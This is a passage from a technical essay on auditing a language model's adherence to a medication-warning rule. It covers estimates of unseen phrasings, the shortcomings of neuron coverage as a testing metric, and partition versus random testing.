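where f₀ is the estimated number of undiscovered species. With 200 phrasings, 30 kinds seen once and 30 still missing, another 200 phrasings should reduce the missing mass from 15% to about 5.5%. This is probably optimistic, because Chao1 underestimates f₀.

Extrapolation also fails if the sampling method changes. Ten minutes into one run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the library's code, and Böhme's formula predicted 71.7% after fifteen minutes. The true figure was 83.3%, because AFL concentrates on variations of inputs that have already reached new code. An auditor who follows up on promising failures similarly changes the probability of sampling each phrasing.

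### Choosing what counts as a kind

Phrasings have no natural equivalent of species, whose boundaries biologists dispute. The auditor might group phrasings by sentence pattern, by a combination of features or by clusters of embeddings. The choice can change the estimate greatly, as these eight messages show.

| Message | Coarse kind | Fine kind |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with blood-pressure pills? | Sentence | Sentence, correct, "can I" |
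| Can I take Advil with my blood-pressure tablets? | Sentence | Sentence, correct, "can I" |
| Is ibuprofen safe with blood-pressure tablets? | Sentence | Sentence, correct, "is" |
| can i take ibuprofin with my blood pressure pills | Sentence | Sentence, misspelt, "can I" |
| ibuprofen bp pills ok | Fragment | Fragment, correct |
| ibuprofen with bp meds? | Fragment | Fragment, correct |
| ibuprofin w bp pils | Fragment | Fragment, misspelt |
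| My back is agony and I'm on blood-pressure tablets. Can I have ibuprofen? | Backstory | Backstory, correct |

Under the coarse grouping, only the backstory occurs once, so the estimated missing mass is 1/8, or 12.5%. Under the fine grouping, four kinds occur once, so the estimate is 50%. If every exact wording counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, found the same effect in text written by a language model. They collected short instructions, such as "no filler words", that can be added to a prompt to improve a model's performance on a task. For each of five benchmarks, they drew 180 instructions and grouped them by word overlap, which is the number of words two instructions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two.

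When two instructions had to overlap by at least 50% to count as the same, nearly every instruction was new and the estimated missing mass stayed close to 100%. With a 25% threshold, the estimated number of kinds of instruction was limited, ranging from about 191 for one benchmark to 550 for another. These were instructions rather than users' requests, but rewordings cause the same difficulty in both.

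Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh found a similar pattern in data from wearable motion sensors. In *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), they measure the total probability of all kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples, which would suit an auditor who wants at least five phrasings of each kind, not just one. This probability rose as they divided the same recordings into 14, 44 and then 78 kinds. However, they calculated it from the observed frequencies, which give unseen kinds a probability of zero, so their results leave out the missing mass.

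Other researchers group language models' answers by meaning. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), for instance, estimates the probability of meanings that haven't yet appeared in a model's answers. Grouping by meaning would be useless for an audit of wording, because all paraphrases of the ibuprofen question would count as one kind and the missing mass would be zero. A more useful grouping separates phrasings that the model might treat differently. Auditors should choose the grouping before seeing the estimate, and report the result under at least one coarser and one finer grouping.

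### Draws that depend on each other

The estimate assumes independent draws, but auditors often ask a generator for a list of different phrasings. Suppose the generator can write only 20 kinds of phrasing and the auditor requests 20 different ones. Each kind occurs once, so the estimated missing mass is 100% even though nothing is left to find. Removing duplicates before counting causes the same error.

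Dependence between sampled phrasings can also make the estimate too low. If a generator reuses its first sentence pattern throughout a list, few kinds of phrasing will occur only once, even though a new list might start from a different pattern.

Separate requests avoid this. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) measured how varied language models' ideas are by asking each model the same open-ended question 1,000 times, independently, and treating answers with sufficiently similar embeddings as the same. An auditor can likewise ask for one phrasing at a time, with identical instructions and no record of earlier answers.

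If that is impractical, the auditor can count how many lists contain each kind of phrasing instead of how many times it occurs. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) describes a similar approach to estimating how many Gregorian chants remain uncatalogued. It records only whether a chant is present in each source. Suppose the auditor has ten independent lists of 20 phrasings each, and 12 kinds occur in only one list. An average list then adds 12/10 = 1.2 kinds to the other nine, so the next list should add about as many. The same method works for real users who send several messages each, with each user's messages treated as one list.

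Spangher and colleagues used a generator that wrote instructions in batches. For one benchmark, they estimated a total of 337 kinds of instruction. When they left out one of the three runs, the estimate ranged from 159 to 498, depending on which run it was.

An auditor who re-estimates the missing mass after every batch and stops once the estimate falls below 5% will tend to stop when chance has made it too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often the tester checks it.

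Their method is based on an imaginary bet. To find out whether that probability is still at least u, the tester starts with a balance of 1 and multiplies it after each test by

1 + λ · (u − z)

Here z is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 if it didn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. As long as the true probability is at least u, the balance can't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the balance reaches 20, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability has fallen below u.

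With u at 2%, λ at 1 and no new failures, this takes 152 tests, slightly more than the 149 the rule of three requires. But a single new failure would multiply the balance by 0.02. Li and colleagues therefore average over many values of λ and many starting points, so that early failures reduce the balance less.

A test of the method used 4,961 sessions between people and coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. The probability of a new kind of failure was about 15% at first, and the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this probability had fallen below 10%. An audit of a single warning would have far fewer kinds of failure, but certifying a rate well below 1% would take several hundred tests even with no failures.

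### Phrasings the generator never writes

The most serious problem is that the estimate applies only to the source being sampled, even if the draws are independent and the kinds are well chosen. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 phrasings and ten kinds occur once. The estimated missing mass is 1%, which is the estimated chance that the model's next phrasing will be of a new kind. If 10% of patients write in a dialect that the model never uses, the suite is missing at least 10% of real traffic. Drawing a million more phrasings from the model could reduce the estimate almost to zero without adding any messages in that dialect.

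Böhme says that his estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can produce, and he compares the fuzzer to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. For the same benchmark, Spangher and colleagues estimated 337 kinds of instruction when they used a small model as the generator and 1,061 when they used a more advanced one.

Weighting can't make up for phrasings that have no chance of appearing in the test sample. Li and colleagues can adjust their bound for a sample that differs from real use, but only if the ratio of each input's frequency in real use to its frequency in testing is known and has an upper limit.

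### Using real messages

The direct solution is to draw messages at random from the hospital's logs. The missing mass then describes current traffic, including the dialects and misspellings that patients use. As with the shares of strata, the hospital could run the auditor's classifier itself and release only the counts n, f₁ and f₂.

If the auditor still needs a generated suite, real messages can show how much of the traffic it covers. The auditor sets aside a random sample of m real messages, sorts them into the same kinds as the suite, and calculates

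coverage of real traffic = (held-out messages whose kind occurs in the suite) / m

Suppose 234 of 300 held-out messages belong to kinds in the suite. The suite's estimated coverage is then 78%, with a standard error of 2.4 points, so about 22% of real messages are of kinds it lacks. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share, from the same 1,000 generated phrasings, was 1%.

Even real messages don't cover all the others, so a perfect score isn't a realistic standard. Under the same grouping, the 200 real patient messages in the first example had a sample coverage of about 85%, so a suite of 1,000 generated phrasings that covers 78% is less complete than those 200 messages. When the audit covers whole conversations, the 500 clusters of user behaviour that Mehri and colleagues built could serve as kinds for this comparison.

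The auditor can use the 66 messages that the suite missed to decide what to add. If 30 are in a dialect and 24 are misspelt fragments, the auditor can add messages of both kinds. Measuring coverage again then requires fresh messages, because the suite now contains kinds chosen to match the first 300. For the same reason, nobody should show the held-out messages to the generator as examples.

Embeddings can be used to measure coverage without sorting items into fixed kinds. *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (2026) draws a neighbourhood around each human recipe, extending to its fifth-nearest human recipe, and counts the neighbourhood as covered if it contains a generated recipe. Prompts built around specific concepts improved coverage, but still left more than half of the neighbourhoods uncovered.

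This version can make coverage look too high. *CADMA* (2026) points out that a few generated samples can make many real regions appear covered when the neighbourhoods overlap. For example, one generated message in the middle of a cluster of anxious messages might cover all of them. Neighbourhoods are also largest where real messages are sparse, so a generated phrasing that only vaguely resembles a rare dialect could count as covering it. Auditors should therefore read some of the matched pairs, particularly those with the most unusual real messages.

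## Why did neuron coverage disappoint as a measure of testing?

Comparing a test suite with held-out messages requires messages from real users. Software testers measure another kind of coverage without user messages, by dividing the system under test into units and calculating the share that a suite reaches. In ordinary software, the units are pieces of code, and in 2017 researchers proposed using the neurons of a neural network. Neuron coverage inspired many variants, but later studies found that a high score is weak evidence of good testing.

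### Code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during testing. The simplest version counts statements:

statement coverage = statements that at least one test runs / all statements

If a program has 200 statements and the tests run 170 of them, statement coverage is 85%. Branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision, so the tests must include a case where a condition is true and one where it is false.

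A low coverage score is useful because tests can't expose a fault in code they never run. A high score is harder to interpret, because a test might run a faulty line and still miss the fault if the numbers happen to give the right answer or if nobody checks the result. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If programmers left the ibuprofen warning out of a pharmacy's software, tests could run every line without exposing the omission.

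The size of a test suite can also make coverage look more useful than it is. Suppose each test independently has a 1% chance of exposing a fault. Ten tests then have about a 10% chance of exposing it, and 100 tests have about a 63% chance. The 100 tests will usually run more of the code too, so coverage and fault detection would rise together even if coverage were useless for choosing between tests.

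Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, removed this effect by comparing suites of the same size. They generated 31,000 suites for five Java systems and measured how many artificial faults each detected. With size fixed, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate. Coverage therefore gave some information beyond the number of tests, but not enough to judge how good a suite was.

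### Counting active neurons

Code coverage is almost useless for neural networks, because the same short program runs for every input and the behaviour depends on numbers learned in training. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of every network they tested. They proposed measuring coverage of neurons instead of code. A neuron is a unit that combines the numbers it receives into a single output, called its activation, which it passes to other neurons.

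Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test set T:

neuron coverage = number of neurons with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T / number of neurons

Here out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires every input to activate the neuron, but the text makes clear that one is enough.)

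The table shows invented activations for a five-neuron network that distinguishes cars from faces. The labels are simplified, since real neurons often don't correspond to a single recognisable feature.

| Neuron | Red car | Pale face | Clown with a red nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Wheel | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Nose | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Eye | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Wing | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

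With a threshold of 0.5, the car covers "red" and "wheel" and the face covers "nose" and "eye". Together they cover four of the five neurons, or 80%.

Adding the clown leaves the score at 80%, because the other two pictures have already activated both "red" and "nose". Yet Pei and colleagues use a red nose to illustrate an error that ordinary testing would miss. Few test images contain one, and the network might mistake the clown for a car. Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so it doesn't register an unusual combination of familiar features.

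### The case for neuron coverage

Supporters of neuron coverage argued that each neuron tends to learn its own feature of the input, so a neuron that stays inactive may represent an untested rule. Pei and colleagues supported this with experiments on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malicious software. With a threshold of 0.75, ten random inputs never covered more than 34% of a network's neurons, so the score, unlike code coverage, could potentially distinguish a small test set from a thorough one.

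They also showed that different kinds of input activate different neurons. In a network with 268 neurons that recognised handwritten digits, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46.

Their program, also called DeepXplore, altered inputs both to make similar networks disagree and to activate previously inactive neurons. It found thousands of errors. In one case, a driving network steered correctly when given a photograph of a road, but steered into the guardrail when the program darkened the image slightly. However, the program recognised errors by the disagreement between networks, so its success doesn't show that neuron coverage helped.

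Pei and colleagues ran the program on digits with and without the coverage goal. In three experiments, adding the goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, for instance from 871 to 776. They considered this acceptable because the inputs were more diverse, and many of the extra disagreements found without the goal might have had the same underlying cause.

But they measured diversity as the average distance between the altered images and their originals. That distance grows whenever the program changes the images more heavily, even if it changes them all in the same way. So the experiment doesn't show that the coverage goal exposed a wider range of faults.

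### Robustness and retraining

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined whether coverage correlates with robustness, a network's ability to keep giving the same answer when an input changes slightly. They trained 25 image classifiers, then retrained each three times with altered images added to the training data, for a total of 100 networks. For each network, they calculated eight coverage scores and several estimates of robustness.

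Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one of these estimates of robustness, with a Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage would be less robust in about 65% of pairs. Coverage had no significant correlation with another estimate. Most of the other coverage scores did no better, and the only positive correlation was weak.

In this part of the study, Dong and colleagues used the same test images for all networks trained on the same data, so the scores differed because the networks differed. But a tester usually has one network and wants to compare several test sets. The study's second analysis is closer to that situation. The researchers checked whether retraining made networks more robust when the added images raised coverage more, and found no sign that it did.

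Developers usually repair the faults that tests expose in a neural network by retraining it, and they can add the failed inputs to the training data. If higher coverage meant better tests, inputs that raise coverage should also be better for retraining. Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained image networks on data with increasing coverage, but the networks didn't improve accordingly.

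Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated much of that work and added a control. They altered images at random, kept those that the network misclassified, and separated the images that raised coverage from those that didn't. They retrained networks on each set. None of 11 quality measures differed significantly between the two groups of networks, although the lowest p-value was 0.079, so a modest benefit from raising coverage is still possible.

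Yan and colleagues had also found that searching for high coverage was a relatively poor way to find errors, and Yang and colleagues confirmed this. Both compared it with methods that calculate which small changes to an image would most mislead the network, and those methods caused errors significantly more often. But they weren't a complete substitute, because retraining the network against them didn't repair the errors that the coverage-guided program had found.

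### Scores that reach their ceiling

These studies used images. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They fine-tuned models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2 for tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive. They first measured coverage on 5,000 ordinary texts that the model had classified correctly.

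These texts covered 100% of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, and even 2,500 texts from a single category covered 99.9%. A tester who added thousands of difficult texts could hardly raise the score, and two suites of very different quality would score about the same.

Neuron coverage easily reaches its maximum because activation is a matter of degree. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that a line of code either runs or doesn't, whereas almost every input activates almost every neuron to some extent. The strength of each neuron's response varies from one input to the next, so a tester may learn very little about a neuron by activating it once.

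A higher threshold leaves more room for the score to rise. At 0.75, the same 5,000 texts covered 83.0% of BERT's neurons, 70.1% of T5's and 37.1% of Llama 2's. But the score then depends on which threshold the tester chooses.

### Arbitrary thresholds

Nobody has a principled way to decide how active a neuron must be to count as tested. In the five-neuron example, the same two pictures, the car and the face, cover 100% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 60% at 0.75.

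Usman and colleagues measured this effect in real image classifiers, using the standard test set of 10,000 images for each. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 recognise handwritten digits, and ResNet20 recognises objects and animals.

| Network | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 61.9% | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 96.1% | 85.7% | 74.0% | 67.1% |
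| ResNet20 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 14.0% |

The threshold even changes the ranking. ResNet20 appears the most thoroughly tested of the three networks at 0.5 and the least at 0.75. A developer who required 70% coverage before releasing a network would approve ResNet20 at 0.5 and reject it at 0.75.

Measuring neuron coverage in a language model also requires choosing how to combine each neuron's activations, because a neuron has a separate activation for each token (a word or part of a word) in the text. Ren and colleagues averaged these activations over the whole text. If they had taken the highest activation instead, more neurons would have passed the threshold and the scores would have reached their ceiling sooner.

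### Larger suites score higher

Neuron coverage can't fall when a tester adds an input, because a covered neuron stays covered. Pei and colleagues measured coverage of 26% to 33% with ten images on their three digit-recognition networks, and 58% to 84% with the full test set of 10,000. A larger test suite is also more likely to contain an input that causes an error. The coverage score and the number of errors found can therefore rise together just because the suite has grown, as can also happen with code coverage.

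Testers can partly avoid this by comparing suites of equal size. When Ren and colleagues expanded a set from 2,500 to 5,000 texts of the same category, BERT's coverage at the highest threshold rose from 59.0% to 67.5%. When they drew the 5,000 texts from two categories instead, it rose to 83.0%. So coverage depended on the suite's content as well as its size. But a more varied suite doesn't necessarily reveal more of the model's errors.

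### New inputs mistaken for errors

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors by making two altered versions of their 5,000 texts. Small changes in the first version left the model's answers the same, while similar changes in the second made the model answer wrongly. They added each version to the originals and measured how much coverage rose. Since both versions were the same size, any difference in the rise should mainly reflect the errors.

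The table gives the average increase in percentage points for two of the criteria. Neuron boundary coverage counts activations outside the range that each neuron showed during training. Decoder-only models, such as Llama 2, generate text and are the basis of most chatbots. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, analyse text, and T5 combines an encoder and a decoder.

| Model type | Neuron coverage at 0.75: harmless changes | Neuron coverage at 0.75: errors | Boundary coverage: harmless changes | Boundary coverage: errors |
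|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 1.9 | 4.1 | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Encoder-only | 2.4 | 2.6 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Encoder and decoder | 2.8 | 3.0 | 20.8 | 19.9 |

In most cases, harmless changes raised coverage nearly as much as errors did. Some criteria had several settings, so there were 33 combinations of score and model type. According to the paper's results table, harmless changes raised the score by an average of 4.6 points across these combinations, and errors raised it by 4.8. About 95% of the increase would therefore have occurred without any errors.

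Ren and colleagues report the extra effect of errors as 0.32% in the abstract and the summary of this finding, but as 0.28% in a passage in the results. The 0.28% is the difference in total gains divided by the 33 combinations. The individual gains in the table average 0.23 points, and all three figures are too small to help a tester.

The effect is probably real, because 16 of the 33 differences were statistically significant. Neuron coverage in decoder-only models is an exception, since errors raised it by more than twice as much as harmless changes did at the highest threshold. That result is worth testing again on newer models. Even in decoder-only models, a tester who saw coverage rise by two points couldn't tell whether the new texts had caused errors or were just different from the old ones.

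This confusion is built into the score, because a previously inactive neuron becomes active when an input differs from earlier ones in some way the network responds to, whether or not the network's answer is right. Coverage can therefore rise when the network handles an unusual input correctly and stay the same when the network gets a familiar one wrong.

### Chasing the score

A measure that is useful for describing a test set can still be a bad target to optimize. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for raising neuron coverage to an existing method for finding images that mislead a network. The reward made the method worse at finding errors. It also made the images look less natural and the network's predictions for them more biased towards particular classes.

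Ordinary inputs soon cover most of the neurons they can activate, so the program can raise the score further only by activating the remaining ones. The easiest way to do that may be to produce images that no camera would take. Errors on such images are little help in predicting how the network will perform in use. Pei and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only certain changes, such as making the whole image lighter or darker, but the coverage score itself does not favour realistic inputs.

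Ren and colleagues got somewhat better results from guided search on text. They generated 10,000 altered texts by making random changes, and 1,589 of them caused errors. When they kept building on texts that raised neuron coverage, the number rose to 1,604, which could easily be chance. When they used neuron coverage and two boundary criteria together, the number rose to 2,045, or 4.56 percentage points more than with random changes. This guidance added about four and a half minutes of computing on classification tasks and more than two hours on tasks such as translation.

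Coverage can therefore be somewhat useful as a guide for searching, even if the final score means little. The fuzzer AFL uses code coverage in much the same way. A tester who uses coverage like this judges the result by the faults found, and doesn't need to claim that 90% coverage is better than 80%.

### What the later criteria improved

Researchers soon tried to fix the ceiling. One approach, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of activations that each neuron showed in training into k equal sections:

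k-multisection coverage = sections that at least one test input reaches / (k × number of neurons)

A test set now gets a full score only if it makes each neuron respond weakly, moderately and strongly. In the evaluation by Usman and colleagues, the standard test set scored 95.0% on LeNet-1 when each neuron's range was divided into ten sections, and 60.2% when it was divided into 1,000. Boundary coverage was only 0.9% for the same images, far below its maximum. But in the study of language models, boundary coverage still rose almost as much after harmless changes as after errors, so giving the score more room to rise didn't solve the more serious problem of telling the two apart.

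Later criteria measure how neurons vary together, which addresses the weakness in the clown example. One of these, NLC, is based on the covariance between the activations of neurons in the same layer. Oddly, adding tests that resemble those already in the set can lower the score. When Ren and colleagues added error-causing texts to the originals in classification tasks, NLC fell for all three models they reported. A revised version ignores inputs that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order in which the tester adds inputs.

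The criteria do better at measuring simple diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 different texts with two repetitive sets, made by slightly altering a small number of those texts many times. One repetitive set was the same size as the original and the other was larger. A good measure should rank the varied texts first, then the larger repetitive set, then the smaller one. On classification tasks, coverage gave this order in 26 of the 33 combinations. For BERT at the highest threshold, the scores were 83.0%, 74.6% and 65.7%, in that order.

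They also tested whether coverage was higher for 5,000 texts from two categories than for 5,000 from one, and higher for 5,000 from one category than for 2,500. Both were true in 30 of 33 combinations. These are real successes, but telling varied texts from near-copies is easy, and many of the criteria are so similar that they hardly count as separate confirmations. Testers can often detect near-copies from the texts alone, without access to the model's neurons, which developers of commercial models rarely provide.

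The study's models were also old and small. BERT dates from 2018, and the largest model had seven billion parameters. The criteria performed similarly across the sizes tested, but the researchers had fine-tuned the models for narrow tasks, so the results may not apply to current chatbots that answer open-ended questions.

Critics have mostly tested general-purpose criteria, and a more specialised one might do better. For example, a 2026 proposal bases coverage on internal representations related to safety instead of counting all neurons equally. A good test of whether this criterion responds to unsafe behaviour or only to unfamiliar inputs would be to compare harmless changes with error-causing ones, as Ren and colleagues did.

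## Would a coverage score for phrasings fail in the same way?

An auditor could apply the idea behind neuron coverage to phrasings by dividing the phrasing space into cells and calculating

coverage = cells that contain at least one test phrasing / all cells

A cell might be a region of embedding space or a combination of linguistic features, such as misspelt fragments in Indian English. Four features with three levels each give 81 cells, so a test suite that reaches 60 of them scores 74%. This is the formula for neuron coverage with cells in place of neurons, and it has several of the same problems.

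### Problems that carry over

Neuron coverage often reached its maximum after very little testing. A score over cells also does this if the cells are coarse. If the cells are the five types of ibuprofen message, one message of each type is enough to score 100%.

Fine cells cause the opposite problem, because even a large test run can reach only a small share of them. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each test message by features of its style, content and deliberate errors, such as misspellings. For an in-car navigation assistant, it uses 13 features with 11,664,000 possible combinations, so one of its runs of 1,000 tests could reach at most 0.009% of them. Its tests for unsafe replies use eight features with 5,600 combinations, and 1,000 tests could reach at most 18% of those. An auditor can therefore get almost any score by changing the number of cells.

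Cell boundaries are also as disputable as the threshold for an active neuron. Linguistic cells are easier to defend, because a reader can see whether a message contains a typing error and argue about whether it matters. Regions of embedding space depend on a clustering algorithm and its settings. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) describes a method that sorted a standard set of 10,000 test images into 40 clusters. By that measure, 40 well-chosen images were as diverse as the whole set.

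Larger suites score higher here too. If all 81 cells are equally likely, 100 random phrasings will cover about 71% of them and 400 will cover about 99%. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, showed that this effect had misled earlier researchers, who added images designed to cause errors, saw coverage rise and concluded that coverage responds to errors. When Chen and colleagues added 5,000 such images to a test set, k-multisection coverage rose from 58.5% to 63.8%. Adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

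Neuron coverage rose almost as much after harmless changes to a text as after changes that caused errors. A coverage score for phrasings is even less related to errors, because the auditor calculates it from the messages alone. A test suite gets the same score whether the model always gives the warning or never does.

A coverage score for phrasings would avoid some of the problems with neuron coverage. An auditor can define a cell for an unusual combination, such as anxious messages in dialect with many typos, while neuron coverage missed unusual combinations such as the clown. Outside auditors can also calculate the score without access to the model's neurons.

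### Failures or users

The main objection to such a score is that its cells may not separate the messages that cause failures from those that don't. Suppose the model omits the warning whenever the user writes "Advil", and the auditor's cells depend on tone, dialect, spelling and length. All kinds of users sometimes write "Advil", so every cell contains a few failing messages. A suite could reach all 81 cells without using the brand name once, and the auditor would report full coverage and no violations.

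Ideally, either every phrasing in a cell would fail or none would, as in the model in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, so testing one phrasing per cell would expose every failure. But Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, point out that testers must draw cell boundaries before they know where the faults are. Once the "Advil" failure is known, anybody can define a cell that contains it, and coverage will seem to have predicted it. Auditors should therefore finalize their cells before testing.

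Defenders of the score can reply that a cell has a purpose even if it predicts nothing. Nobody is harmed if one neuron stays inactive during testing, but if a suite contains no messages in African American English, the auditor has no direct evidence about how the model treats people who write that way. That evidence is worth having whether the violation rate for them is high, low or the same as for everyone else.

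This reply supports testing the cells that correspond to groups of users more than it supports the score itself. Many cells don't correspond to any group, since the same person may send a neat question in the morning and a misspelt fragment at night. The score also counts a cell as covered after one phrasing. If the model passes a single test in a cell, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate there is still 95%. After ten passes it is 26%, and after thirty it is about 10%. An auditor who cares about the people in a cell should therefore set the minimum number of tests higher than one.

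### What partition testing can and can't guarantee

Software engineers had a similar argument long before neural networks became common. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tests every class. In random testing, the tester draws at random from the whole set of inputs. A well-known 1979 textbook called random testing "probably the poorest" method of choosing tests, while another book recommended it for the final test of a program.

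Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared the two in simulations and concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective. The comparison uses two formulas. If V is the overall violation rate, n independent random tests find at least one violation with probability

P(random) = 1 − (1 − V)ⁿ

If cell h has violation rate v_h and gets n_h tests, the probability is

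P(cells) = 1 − Π (1 − v_h)^(n_h), multiplied over the cells

Suppose 90% of the traffic falls in a large cell and 10% in a small one, the overall violation rate is 2%, and the auditor can run 20 tests. The table gives the chance of finding at least one violation.

| Where the violations are | 20 random tests | 10 tests in each cell | 18 in the large cell, 2 in the small |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the small cell (which then fails 20% of the time) | 33% | 89% | 36% |
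| Spread evenly | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| All in the large cell (which then fails 2.2% of the time) | 33% | 20% | 33% |

Both divided designs have 100% coverage in every row, yet their chance of finding a violation ranges from 20% to 89%. Testing the cells equally is better than random testing whenever the small cell has the higher violation rate, and worse whenever the large one does. An auditor can't tell from the coverage score which case applies.

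Weyuker and Jeng (1991) studied these conditions mathematically in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) explain in their survey of this research, *Proportional sampling strategy*, that dividing the inputs into classes works well if at least one class has a high failure rate. If all the classes have low failure rates and the tester takes too few samples from some of them, this method can be many times less effective than random testing.

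Hamlet and Taylor repeated the simulations of Duran and Ntafos with many other settings. In one version, a program's inputs were divided into 25 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of being one where the program almost always failed, and in the remaining classes it failed less than 5% of the time. One test per class found a failure in 75% of cases, compared with 66% for 25 random tests. In every variation of this model, random testing was at least 80% as effective as testing by class, and a few extra random tests could make up the difference.

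The gap widened when Hamlet and Taylor made the classes with high failure rates less common in use. The chance of finding a failure was then 71% with one test per class and 48% with random tests. Auditors worry about this situation when they suspect a model serves speakers of a rare dialect badly.

In another simulation, one class was heavily used and 24 were "hidden", meaning random tests seldom reached them. For low overall failure rates, testing each class was clearly better if at least 1% of the hidden classes failed on every input. If only 0.1% did, random testing was significantly better.

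Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it concentrates tests where failures are likely. Making the classes more uniform helped surprisingly little. They therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to parts of a program that somebody has reason to distrust, such as code written by the least experienced programmer. For the ibuprofen rule, an auditor might suspect messages in dialect, because models have performed worse for dialect speakers before. The auditor might also suspect typing errors that turn one drug's name into another's.

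### Proportional allocation

Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended Weyuker and Jeng's analysis. They showed that if each class gets tests in proportion to its size, partition testing is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. The design in the table that splits the tests 18 and 2 meets this condition. Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation has this guarantee for every program.

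The guarantee follows from a standard inequality. If a cell with a share W_h of the traffic gets W_h · n tests, the chance of finding no violation is

[Π (1 − v_h)^(W_h)]ⁿ

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the cells' pass rates. The corresponding expression for random testing is 1 − V, their weighted arithmetic mean. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so proportional allocation never misses violations more often than random testing does.

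The guaranteed gain is small, at most three percentage points in the table. Chen and colleagues report an experiment with errors planted in published programs. Dividing the inputs into as many equal classes as there were tests improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at best.

Allocating tests in exact proportion to class size often requires fractions of a test. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with one test in each class, then repeatedly adding a test to the class with the fewest tests relative to its size. The tester can stop at any point and still have a sensible allocation.

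Proportional allocation is a cautious choice for auditors who know nothing about where the failures are, but it may be too cautious for someone who wants to protect small groups. Suppose one of the two cells has a violation rate of 20%, the other has none, and the auditor doesn't know which is which. Ten tests in each cell have an 89% chance of finding a violation either way. Random testing has a 33% chance if the violations are in the small cell and a 98% chance if they are in the large one, which averages 66%. The overall violation rate is nine times as high if the violations are in the large cell, so random testing tends to miss failures that affect few users.

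These formulas also assume that the tester draws phrasings from each cell as they occur in use. If the tester instead uses fragments written by a language model, which are tidier than real ones, even proportional allocation could be worse than drawing real messages at random. Messages that fit several dialects are another problem, because the theory requires cells that don't overlap.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

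A suite can be good for finding violations but bad for estimating how common they are. In the example with all the violations in the small cell, the true violation rate is 2%, but ten tests in each cell would give an unweighted estimate of 10% on average. With all the violations in the large cell, the estimate would average 1.1%. Weighting the cells by their traffic removes this bias, but the coverage score is 100% with or without the weighting.

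Hamlet and Taylor make the same distinction between looking for failures and gaining confidence in a program. By their calculation, testers need about 4.6 million successful random tests to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses. One successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses, and choosing the classes well can't make up for a difference that large.

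In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, Nair, James and colleagues (1998) defended partition testing as useful and disputed some of the earlier findings that it was inefficient. Both sides mostly compared mathematical models, though. For phrasings, the answer depends on whether real violations cluster in the cells that auditors choose.

### Evidence from image classifiers

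The best-known evidence that varied inputs expose more faults comes from Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They studied five types of image classifier on four datasets. A separate network turned each image into a list of numbers, much like an embedding, and they measured the diversity of a set of images by

geometric diversity = det(F · Fᵀ)

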